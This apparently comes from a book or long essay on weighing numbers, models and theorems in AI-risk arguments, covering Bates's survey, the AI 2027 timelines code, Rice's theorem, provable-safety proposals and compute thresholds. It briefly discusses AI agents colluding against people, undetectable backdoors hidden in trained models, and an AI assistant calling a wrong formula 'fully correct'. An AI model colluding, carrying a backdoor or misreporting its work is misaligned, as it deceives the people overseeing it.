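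Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox came from using single guesses for uncertain quantities. They illustrated this with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars, where a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions all hold. If each condition has a probability of 0.1, there are 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is far below one in a trillion trillion. If each probability is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance that the galaxy is empty rises to about 21%.

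The average number of civilisations per galaxy can be high even when many galaxies are empty, because a few very crowded ones raise it. For example, if a galaxy is equally likely to have 200 civilisations or none, the average is 100, but finding the galaxy empty should not be surprising because there is a 50% chance of it.

When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges that reflected scientists' uncertainty, some spanning many powers of ten, they calculated a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Their ranges are open to dispute, especially the one for how often life begins. But the calculation is working mathematics by the deletion test, because without it a reader could not see that the same best guesses are compatible with both a crowded galaxy and a good chance of an empty one.

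### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, applied the same technique to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund. The foundation offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it counted any estimate below 3% as a major change.

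Bates asked 42 readers of websites about AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI arrives. A computer then generated 5,000 artificial estimates by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of these estimates, calculated from their odds, but the same survey supports a wide range of totals.

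| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Respondents' direct estimates, averaged | 23.2% |
| Average answer at each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own product, ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| 5,000 mixed estimates, ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Each person's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| 5,000 mixed estimates, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Bates explained the low result by noting that one low answer drags a product down and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. This is why about half of the artificial estimates came out below 3%, but it doesn't make the risk 1.6%. The ordinary mean, which already takes the low estimates into account, is 9.65%, well above the fund's threshold.

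One commenter used a bet to explain the problem. You win if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. If you get $80 for winning and pay $20 for losing, you gain $5 on average and should take the bet. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would put your chance at 9%, expect to lose $11, and turn the bet down.

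A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the overall chance of one is the average of the possible chances, however unevenly they are spread. The Drake equation is different because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know whether N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, is zero, and the average of N doesn't determine that.

Mixing different people's answers can also make the estimate too low. Suppose Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's answers multiply to one in a million and Bjorn's to 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every mixture includes some of Aida's low numbers. The effect is smaller in the survey, where the mean is 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together and 9.65% when they are mixed.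 Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the steps are strongly correlated, but judged the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the conclusion.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on the most extreme answers. When Bates excluded the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the estimate rose to about 7%. Bates had already changed answers of 0% to 1%, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Changing them to 0.1% would have been just as defensible and would have lowered the result.

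Bates cared more about the spread than the 1.6%. If we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a very dangerous one, it is worth spending a lot of money to find out which, and a plan designed for the average suits neither world. This is a good argument, but the survey doesn't establish its premise, because the spread comes from disagreement between respondents. If every respondent had answered 50% at every step, there would have been no spread, even if each of them thought the problem was either almost trivial or almost hopeless.

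### The AI 2027 timelines model

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. To support the dates, Lifland and colleagues built a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do the work of a company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. They presented 2027 as a plausible year, not their median forecast.

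One version of the simulation starts from METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems can complete. It picks a doubling time, a target horizon and other inputs at random from set ranges, calculates when the horizon will reach the target, and repeats this many times. In somewhat under half of the runs, growth is "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

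Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. These times total at most 10T, however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value. The following illustration uses that doubling time and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
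|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 second | 10 working years | 9.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 working years | 8.6 years | 3.4 years |

In the last column, starting with an AI that is 900 times less capable by this measure delays the superhuman coder by only five months. Making the target a hundred times harder delays it by about four months. The result depends on the first doubling time and the 10% speedup per doubling. It hardly depends on what AI can do now or what a superhuman coder needs to do, the two things one would expect to matter most. If the speedup were 5% instead, the first row would give 4.2 years, and at 15% it would give 2.3.

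The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the roughly 300 lines of code for a long review, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). titotal's main objection was that this particular curve had neither a good theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data. The runs labelled "exponential" weren't exponential either, because the code separately sped up progress as AI began to help with research. titotal also complained that some of the most important numbers had no range of uncertainty.

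The authors gave two reasons to expect some acceleration. An AI that can do a one-month project may need few new skills to do a two-month one, and horizons had doubled faster in 2024 than in earlier years. These are reasons to take accelerating curves seriously, but not to favor one that reaches infinity in under four years over the others.

Others who examined the model disagreed about how serious the problem was. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a forecaster who had earlier experimented with the code reported setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but argued in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He has a point, because a trend can change and a forecaster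 may have good reasons to expect that. But a curve that is based less on data needs more support of some other kind.

Lifland discussed the objections with titotal and released a revised model in June 2025, shortly before the critique came out. titotal thought the revision fixed some of the problems but left most of them. In the critique, titotal argued that a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching reality before anyone relies on it, and objected that people were basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that he wasn't sure which model titotal would consider less bad. He added that readers could see from it where the forecast came from, and that other people could now improve on it.

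Because Lifland and colleagues published their model's code, titotal could find the weak assumption and readers can replace it, as economists did with the constants in the tariff formula. But being the best available doesn't make the model good enough to base life decisions on. Repeating a simulation thousands of times only explores the uncertainty built into it. The most important uncertainty here was the shape of the curve, so a reader would learn more from three runs with different curves than from thousands with the same one.

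In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the April version had. The project attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before that point. Since changing how this feedback loop was modelled moved the forecast by years, citations should specify the version.

### Tiny probabilities and vast payoffs

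Some proposals multiply a very small probability by an enormous benefit. Suppose a $1 million project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. In expectation it saves 10 million lives, or ten per dollar, whereas effective global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one life.

The result of a sensitivity test depends on how far the probability is lowered. At one in a trillion, the project would still save a life for every $100, but at one in a quadrillion it would cost $100,000 per life and the charities would be better. No one has evidence that could distinguish these probabilities from each other or from the original one in a billion. The project might also make things worse, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. If the chance of that is also one in a billion, and the loss would be as large as the gain, the expected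 benefit is zero. The calculation therefore needs an accurate value for the difference between two tiny probabilities, and nobody can measure either one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a more general answer in "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)" (2011). He argued that an estimate is only one piece of evidence. A sensible person also has a prior, which is what she would believe about such a project before seeing the estimate, and she should combine the two according to how reliable each is. If both have the bell shape of a normal distribution, the combination is:

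adjusted value = (prior × e² + estimate × s²) / (e² + s²)

Here s, the standard deviation of the prior, measures how much projects of this kind vary, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. A larger e gives the prior more weight. Suppose projects typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, and s is 1.

| Estimate | Error (e) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
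| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

The careful estimate of 5 ends up ranked far above the wild estimate of 1,000, which should barely change your beliefs. This fits common sense. You might ask a stranger how he plans to double your money, but you would probably walk away if he promised to multiply it by a million.

Karnofsky's adjustment has a weakness too, because its result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. With an s of 1, a project that does 10 units of good is nine standard deviations from the average, so the formula treats it as practically impossible. But real projects may differ by multiples. Suppose 95% of them are within a factor of ten of the typical one, and the estimate of 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The same kind of weighting, applied to powers of ten, then gives a median of about 4. If 95% of projects are within a factor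 of a hundred, it gives about 32. An author who uses a prior to dismiss a large estimate therefore has to defend the prior too, and for a technology without close precedents that may be no easier than defending the estimate.

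## Judging theorems and formal guarantees

A theorem has an advantage over an estimate because its conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. But a correct proof can still fail to support the policy claim it accompanies. Suppose a proposal defines an aligned AI as one that never takes a harmful action, then proves that no aligned AI will ever take a harmful action. The proof is correct, but it doesn't help anyone build or recognise such an AI.

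A reader can catch most problems of this kind in four steps.

1. State the theorem exactly, including words such as "every", "some" and "if".
2. List its assumptions, which often hide in the definitions.
3. Match each assumption to the real system.
4. Compare what the author proved with what the author claims.

The third step matters for a surprising theorem that Levine (2026) explains to mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. FairBot is a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Mihály Barász, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. They also proved that no program can exploit FairBot, provided that FairBot's proof system proves only true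 statements about the programs.

The theorem assumes that each program can read the other's source code and search for proofs without limit. Today's AI agents run on large neural networks, so an opponent with access to an agent's code could prove very little about what it will do. Levine presents the theorem as a proof of concept and warns that transparent AI agents might also collude against people. A proposal could cite the theorem to show that programs can cooperate where classical game theory predicts betrayal, but not to predict that AI agents will cooperate.

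### Rice's theorem and the claim that nobody can verify AI

One forum post argues that provable safety is impossible for general-purpose AI. It relies mainly on a list of theorems, starting with one Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never prints the launch code". Suppose that some programs have the property and others lack it. Then no algorithm can take any program whatsoever and always answer correctly, yes or no, whether it has the property. (The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily tell whether a program has more than 100 lines.)

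The proof is short. If a checker could always determine whether a program will print the launch code, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever stops. We would write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the launch code. The new program prints the code exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so the checker can't exist.

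The theorem depends on the words "any program whatsoever" and "always".

| Goal | Does Rice's theorem rule it out? |
|---|---|
| One checker that gives the right yes or no for every program | Yes |
| A proof that one particular program is safe | No |
| A checker that may answer "don't know" | No |
| A rule that people run only programs that come with a proof | No |
| Finding out what a program does in its first million steps on a given input | No, because one can run it |

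Programmers rely on the approach in the third row every day. Many compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors. As a result, they also reject some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite.

The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. A language model choosing its next word does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length, so in principle someone could try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and testing a billion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. An agent that keeps writing and rereading files is closer to the unlimited programs of the theorem, but it too runs on a finite machine. The practical obstacle is therefore the amount of computation needed. This matters for policy because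 better methods can reduce that amount, even though they can't get around a theorem.

The post also infers from a result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees. Proof checking is a counterexample. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small amount of code, yet it can check proofs from an AI of any size. In another paper on the post's reference list, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers could build AIs out of parts with proven properties.

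The post sensibly recommends layered defences, formally verifiable subsystems and planning for the risk that remains. It has better evidence for these than Rice's theorem, such as poisoned training data and hardware tampering that current tests miss. The theorem fails the deletion test here because the recommendations would stand without it. The headline claim of impossibility does depend on the theorem, but the theorem doesn't support it. Rice's theorem would be a valid objection to a different proposal, such as a law requiring a certification tool that handles any program a company submits and never makes a mistake.

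### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers hope to obtain the proofs that the post considers impossible. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AIs produce designs with proofs that the designs meet human requirements. People would check the proofs with simple, trusted software, and hardware would not run anything that lacked a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably meet those requirements.

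In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), written for the British government research funder ARIA, Dalrymple suggested combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), he and colleagues divided the task into three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within the model.

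Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson noted that about half of Mars missions have failed and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

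Dickson thought the threats people fear most would be much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had mentioned DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce harmful sequences. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. He added that even with a correct proof, a buyer couldn't tell from it whether the machine in front of them matched the one in the proof.

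Omohundro replied that a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences and sign each one cryptographically, so the machine would only have to check the signature and nobody would need to simulate a body. He also pointed out that engineers build reliable bridges by following design rules, and a computer can check whether a design follows them. A commenter answered that such rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, but a hostile designer could follow every rule and still build one that collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, but saw this as a reason for more formal proof.

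Other defenders said that Dalrymple and colleagues were asking for a limit on the probability of harm, not for certainty. Dickson doubted that this would help, since even a 1% chance of making a pathogen is too high. A limit of one in a billion would be very useful, but it would be only as trustworthy as the probabilities in the world model.

Omohundro's DNA machine is a good example for applying the four steps. The theorem might be that, for every sequence, the control program starts synthesis only if the sequence carries a valid signature from the board. The claim is that nobody can use the machine to make a pathogen. Deriving the claim from the theorem requires at least four assumptions.

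| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The chip runs the program as the model describes | An attacker flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading the cells next to them, a real technique called Rowhammer |
| Only the control program can start synthesis | A technician rewires the machine |
| Only the board can produce valid signatures | Somebody steals the board's key |
| Approved sequences are harmless | The board makes a mistake, or a customer joins approved fragments together |

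Better hardware and further proofs could help with the first three, but the fourth depends on biology and on people's judgment. The guarantee wouldn't establish that the machine is safe, but it would still be worth having because it would block the easiest route to misuse, typing in the sequence of a known virus.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Dickson's objections are strong against proofs that an AI will never cause harm, but much weaker against proofs about a machine's software. In the discussion, Omohundro described his aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is a more modest goal than building an AI that provably never lies.

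Omohundro also stretched a theorem when he argued that formal methods are unavoidable because, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has must have a proof. Gödel showed that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in everything that satisfies them. A statement can be true of the actual system without meeting that condition. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and sound an alarm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm will never sound, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that those axioms can't prove that it won't. Stronger axioms could prove this, but the axioms used for a physical machine may leave out whatever makes it safe or dangerous.

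### A narrow guarantee for 123 software libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published a more limited kind of guarantee in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

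The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on many varied inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned OSS-Fuzz's tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. They show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

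Testing alone could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits and tests can cover only a tiny share of them. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude fixed them.

The assumptions are specific enough to compare with a real computer. The proofs cover single-threaded programs that use a fixed amount of memory and run on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other processors, so their compiled code is different. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem covers the repaired version, not the one people had already installed.

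Others are working on the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week later, presents a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. Both projects verify compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

A proof that a program never crashes is also much weaker than a proof that it has no bugs. A payment program that accepts a transfer of minus $500 might never crash, but it could let a user take money from somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as violations of the unwritten rules for how software should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A proof can rule them out only if somebody writes the rules down. The seL4 operating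 system kernel has a stronger proof, which shows that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what a detailed specification requires, but experts took years to write the specification and proof.

The word "verified" doesn't tell a reader which of these guarantees a product has. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified software. Symbolic Software accused Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and blocking its account, and Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. A customer would have needed to know exactly which code and which properties the proofs covered.

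The Ethereum Foundation set a good example when it announced proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a computer ran a program correctly. It listed all the assumptions behind the proofs, including the correctness of a formal description of RISC-V processors, written in the language Sail, and of the tool that translates this description into Lean, a widely used proof checker. A separate team verifying xv6, a small operating system, later reported 11 bugs in xv6, as well as one in the Sail description and one in the translation tool. The SP1 proofs may still be correct, but the last two bugs show that the Foundation was right to list both assumptions.

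### Theorems that depend on an unproved assumption

Some theorems rest on an assumption that experts believe but nobody has proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most important such assumptions in computer science until AI systems refuted it in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of up to three things to be true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity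 theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis holds, this other problem is hard". They are all still correct, but they no longer show that anything is hard. The status of their conclusions varies.

Some of the conclusions are now false. Suppose a school wants to fit n exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. The hypothesis implied that finding such a timetable takes exponential time in the worst case. But the problem can be written as 3-SAT with 3n variables, one for each pairing of an exam with a slot. The clauses require that each exam has at least one slot and that no two exams sharing a student have the same slot. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT therefore also speeds up exam timetabling.

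Other conclusions have lost their support without being shown false. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and biologists use it to compare DNA. The usual method takes about n² steps for two texts of length n, or a trillion for two sequences of a million letters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no method can do much better unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false. That version has now been refuted, so a method that takes only a billion steps might exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one. The title of their paper includes the condition, so readers can easily see what has changed.

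AI safety has conditional theorems too. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who trains a model could hide a backdoor in it that nobody can feasibly find by querying the model. A proposal might cite this to argue that testing can't replace oversight of training. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that no forger can succeed in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the key's length. The refutation doesn't contradict this assumption. An algorithm that takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but for n = 1,024 it would still need about 2¹⁰² steps, far too many for any computer. A proposal that relies on the theorem should name its assumption so that readers know which new results would affect it.

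### When AI writes the mathematics

A long derivation used to be weak evidence that an idea deserved attention, because it showed that somebody had put in a lot of work, but it no longer shows this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the library proofs ran to 180 million lines.

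Fluent mathematics may be wrong if no proof checker has verified it. Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, describes using Claude and ChatGPT in late 2025 to extend his students' work on estimating integrals. When he asked one of them to correct a formula, its answer, labelled "fully correct", was missing some factorials. The other assistant gave the right formula. Bui-Thanh found the collaboration productive overall, and models have improved greatly since then. But a reader who couldn't do the algebra could not have told which of the two equally confident answers was right.

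Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense while writing a formal proof, because a proof checker will reject any invalid step and the AI can try again. He is right about validity, but the checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the accompanying prose.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give a neat example. Researchers took a false piece of reasoning: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They asked an AI to translate the false statement into Lean, and it wrote:

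For every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is never met counts as true, whatever it concludes. For example, no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5 (the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on), so Lean would accept a proof that if a natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, then x = 52. A reader can check for this problem by asking for one example that meets all the theorem's conditions. If a safety theorem begins "for every AI system that satisfies the following", its author should be able to name such a system.

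This kind of mistranslation is common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the software's behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that experts are needed, but the Lean example is easy to confirm by hand. They also agree that AI-written formal models are very good at finding bugs, which doesn't require the model to be perfect.

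In June 2026 a working group that included mathematicians and philosophers issued a similar warning in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They wrote that AI can produce plausible but incorrect arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs, and that formal versions have the same problem because someone must translate between code and human concepts. They also objected to companies using mathematical results to advertise the general reasoning ability of their products. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", they advised policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. That is still good advice after the results of autumn 2026, because although those proofs are correct, a proof about 3-SAT is not evidence that the model that produced it is safe.

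Valid mathematics can also make a false theory look respectable. *Admissibility of Mathematical Evidence*, a LessWrong essay, reports that its writers got an AI to produce valid mathematics in support of Time Cube, a notorious internet theory that each day is really four simultaneous days. The essay doesn't show the mathematics, but one could choose four points on the equator, 90 degrees apart, and define a "day" as one full turn of one point. The Earth then completes four simultaneous days every 24 hours. Every step is valid, but the conclusion comes entirely from the definition, as it did for the AI that is harmless because "aligned" means harmless.

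Forums and preprint servers have responded mostly by restricting who can post what. LessWrong, where many arguments about AI risk first appear, adopted a policy on AI-assisted writing in 2025. It also holds new users to a higher standard, and its moderators judged that the essay about Time Cube did not quite meet it. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the largest preprint server in the field, stopped accepting survey and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing a flood of AI-written submissions. The less selective server viXra opened a separate site for AI-assisted papers. These rules reduce the volume of submissions, but they filter papers by type, author or method of writing, so a decorative theorem written by a person can still get through.

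## Deciding whether a rule or safety decision should rest on a number

Regulators and companies usually have to act without a proof, and many rely on a number instead. A number in a rule can be a measured risk, a proxy for something harder to observe, or an agreed cutoff. Drink-driving laws involve all three, since researchers have measured how crash risk rises with blood alcohol, blood alcohol is a proxy for impairment, and the legal limit is an agreed cutoff.

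Richard Blomberg and colleagues compared American drivers who had crashed with other drivers on the same roads. They estimated in 2005 that a blood alcohol level of 0.08% makes a crash about 2.7 times as likely. That is a measured risk, and anyone who relies on it has to defend the data, the method and the margin of error.

Police at the roadside can't measure how likely a driver is to crash, so they measure alcohol. A proxy like this needs evidence that it tracks what people care about and an account of where it fails. For example, an exhausted but sober driver will pass a breath test.

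The legal blood alcohol limit for driving is an agreed line. It is 0.08% in most American states but 0.05% in Utah and much of Europe, although alcohol affects drivers the same way in all of them. Nobody claims that 0.079% is safe. The line has to be clear, easy to check, hard to evade, and set by somebody with the authority to do so. It should also be in a sensible range, but calling it arbitrary is a weak objection, because any exact line would be. Arbitrariness would be a serious objection to a measurement of risk.

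### Training compute

The best-known numbers in AI law are agreed thresholds for a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

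Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its compute. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and some models use only a fraction of them at a time.)

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
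|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek reported that its model beat Meta's on most benchmarks, although it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The EU's proxy, training compute, therefore ranked these two models in the wrong order. To allow for such cases, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, and lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that it is an exception.

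Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for compute thresholds in 2024. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, developers can estimate the amount before they start training, and large training runs cost so much that a threshold exempts most small companies and academics. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which precautions a model needs.

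Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base a threshold on. Small models keep overtaking larger ones from a year or two before. Models can also perform better by doing more computation when they answer a question, and the thresholds don't count that computation.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months, so increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models above it. Probably only one or two models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ when negotiators agreed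 on it in December 2023, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025.

Legislators have planned for revision. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and SB 53 requires a California state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a US federal threshold of 10²⁶, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

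How accurate a proxy must be depends on what the rule requires of models above the threshold. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, partly because a threshold based on size might give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent critical harms and be able to shut their models down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Applying a disclosure rule to the wrong model wastes some staff time, so a crude proxy is much easier to justify for that kind of rule than for a ban.

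### Why institutions ask for numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He argued that governments rely on it so heavily because officials need a defence against people who don't trust them, not because they are copying the success of physics.

His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 Congress required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. At first the Corps's engineers had a lot of discretion in calculating these. Then railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged their calculations, and the government responded with more and more detailed rules about what to count. French state engineers, an elite that few outsiders dared to challenge, also calculated costs and benefits but kept much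 more room for judgment.

Porter's account explains why people want a number, but even an inaccurate number can satisfy them. His account also helps explain the pressure on AI companies, which assess the safety of products they want to sell. An agreed threshold can help, even a crude one, because it stops officials from treating friends and enemies differently. A risk estimate offers less protection if the people it is supposed to restrain also choose its inputs.

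Ralph Strauch was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which had done much to spread mathematical analysis through the American government. In papers from 1974 and 1975, he described many policy problems as "squishy", meaning that no formal statement of them captures what people need to decide. An analyst has to replace such a problem with a well-defined one, solve that, and then interpret the solution as advice about the original. The replacement and the interpretation both depend on judgment, and a rigorous solution cannot make up for bad judgment in either.

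Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the open release of powerful AI models. An analyst might turn this into the question of which policy minimises expected deaths over ten years. The calculation could be correct and still omit the policy's effects on competition, research and who holds power. Strauch wanted analysts to keep using quantitative models, but he objected when decision-makers treated a model as a substitute for the problem rather than as one perspective on it.

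### Risk analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear power shows what quantified risk analysis can do under fairly good conditions. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team started with events such as a broken pipe and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. For each system, they worked backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could disable it. Where they could, they took failure rates from industrial records.

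The estimated chance of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary also claimed that a hundred reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, with a chance of one in a million each year.

Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the error bands. It also said the summary described the study poorly. But it considered the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable.

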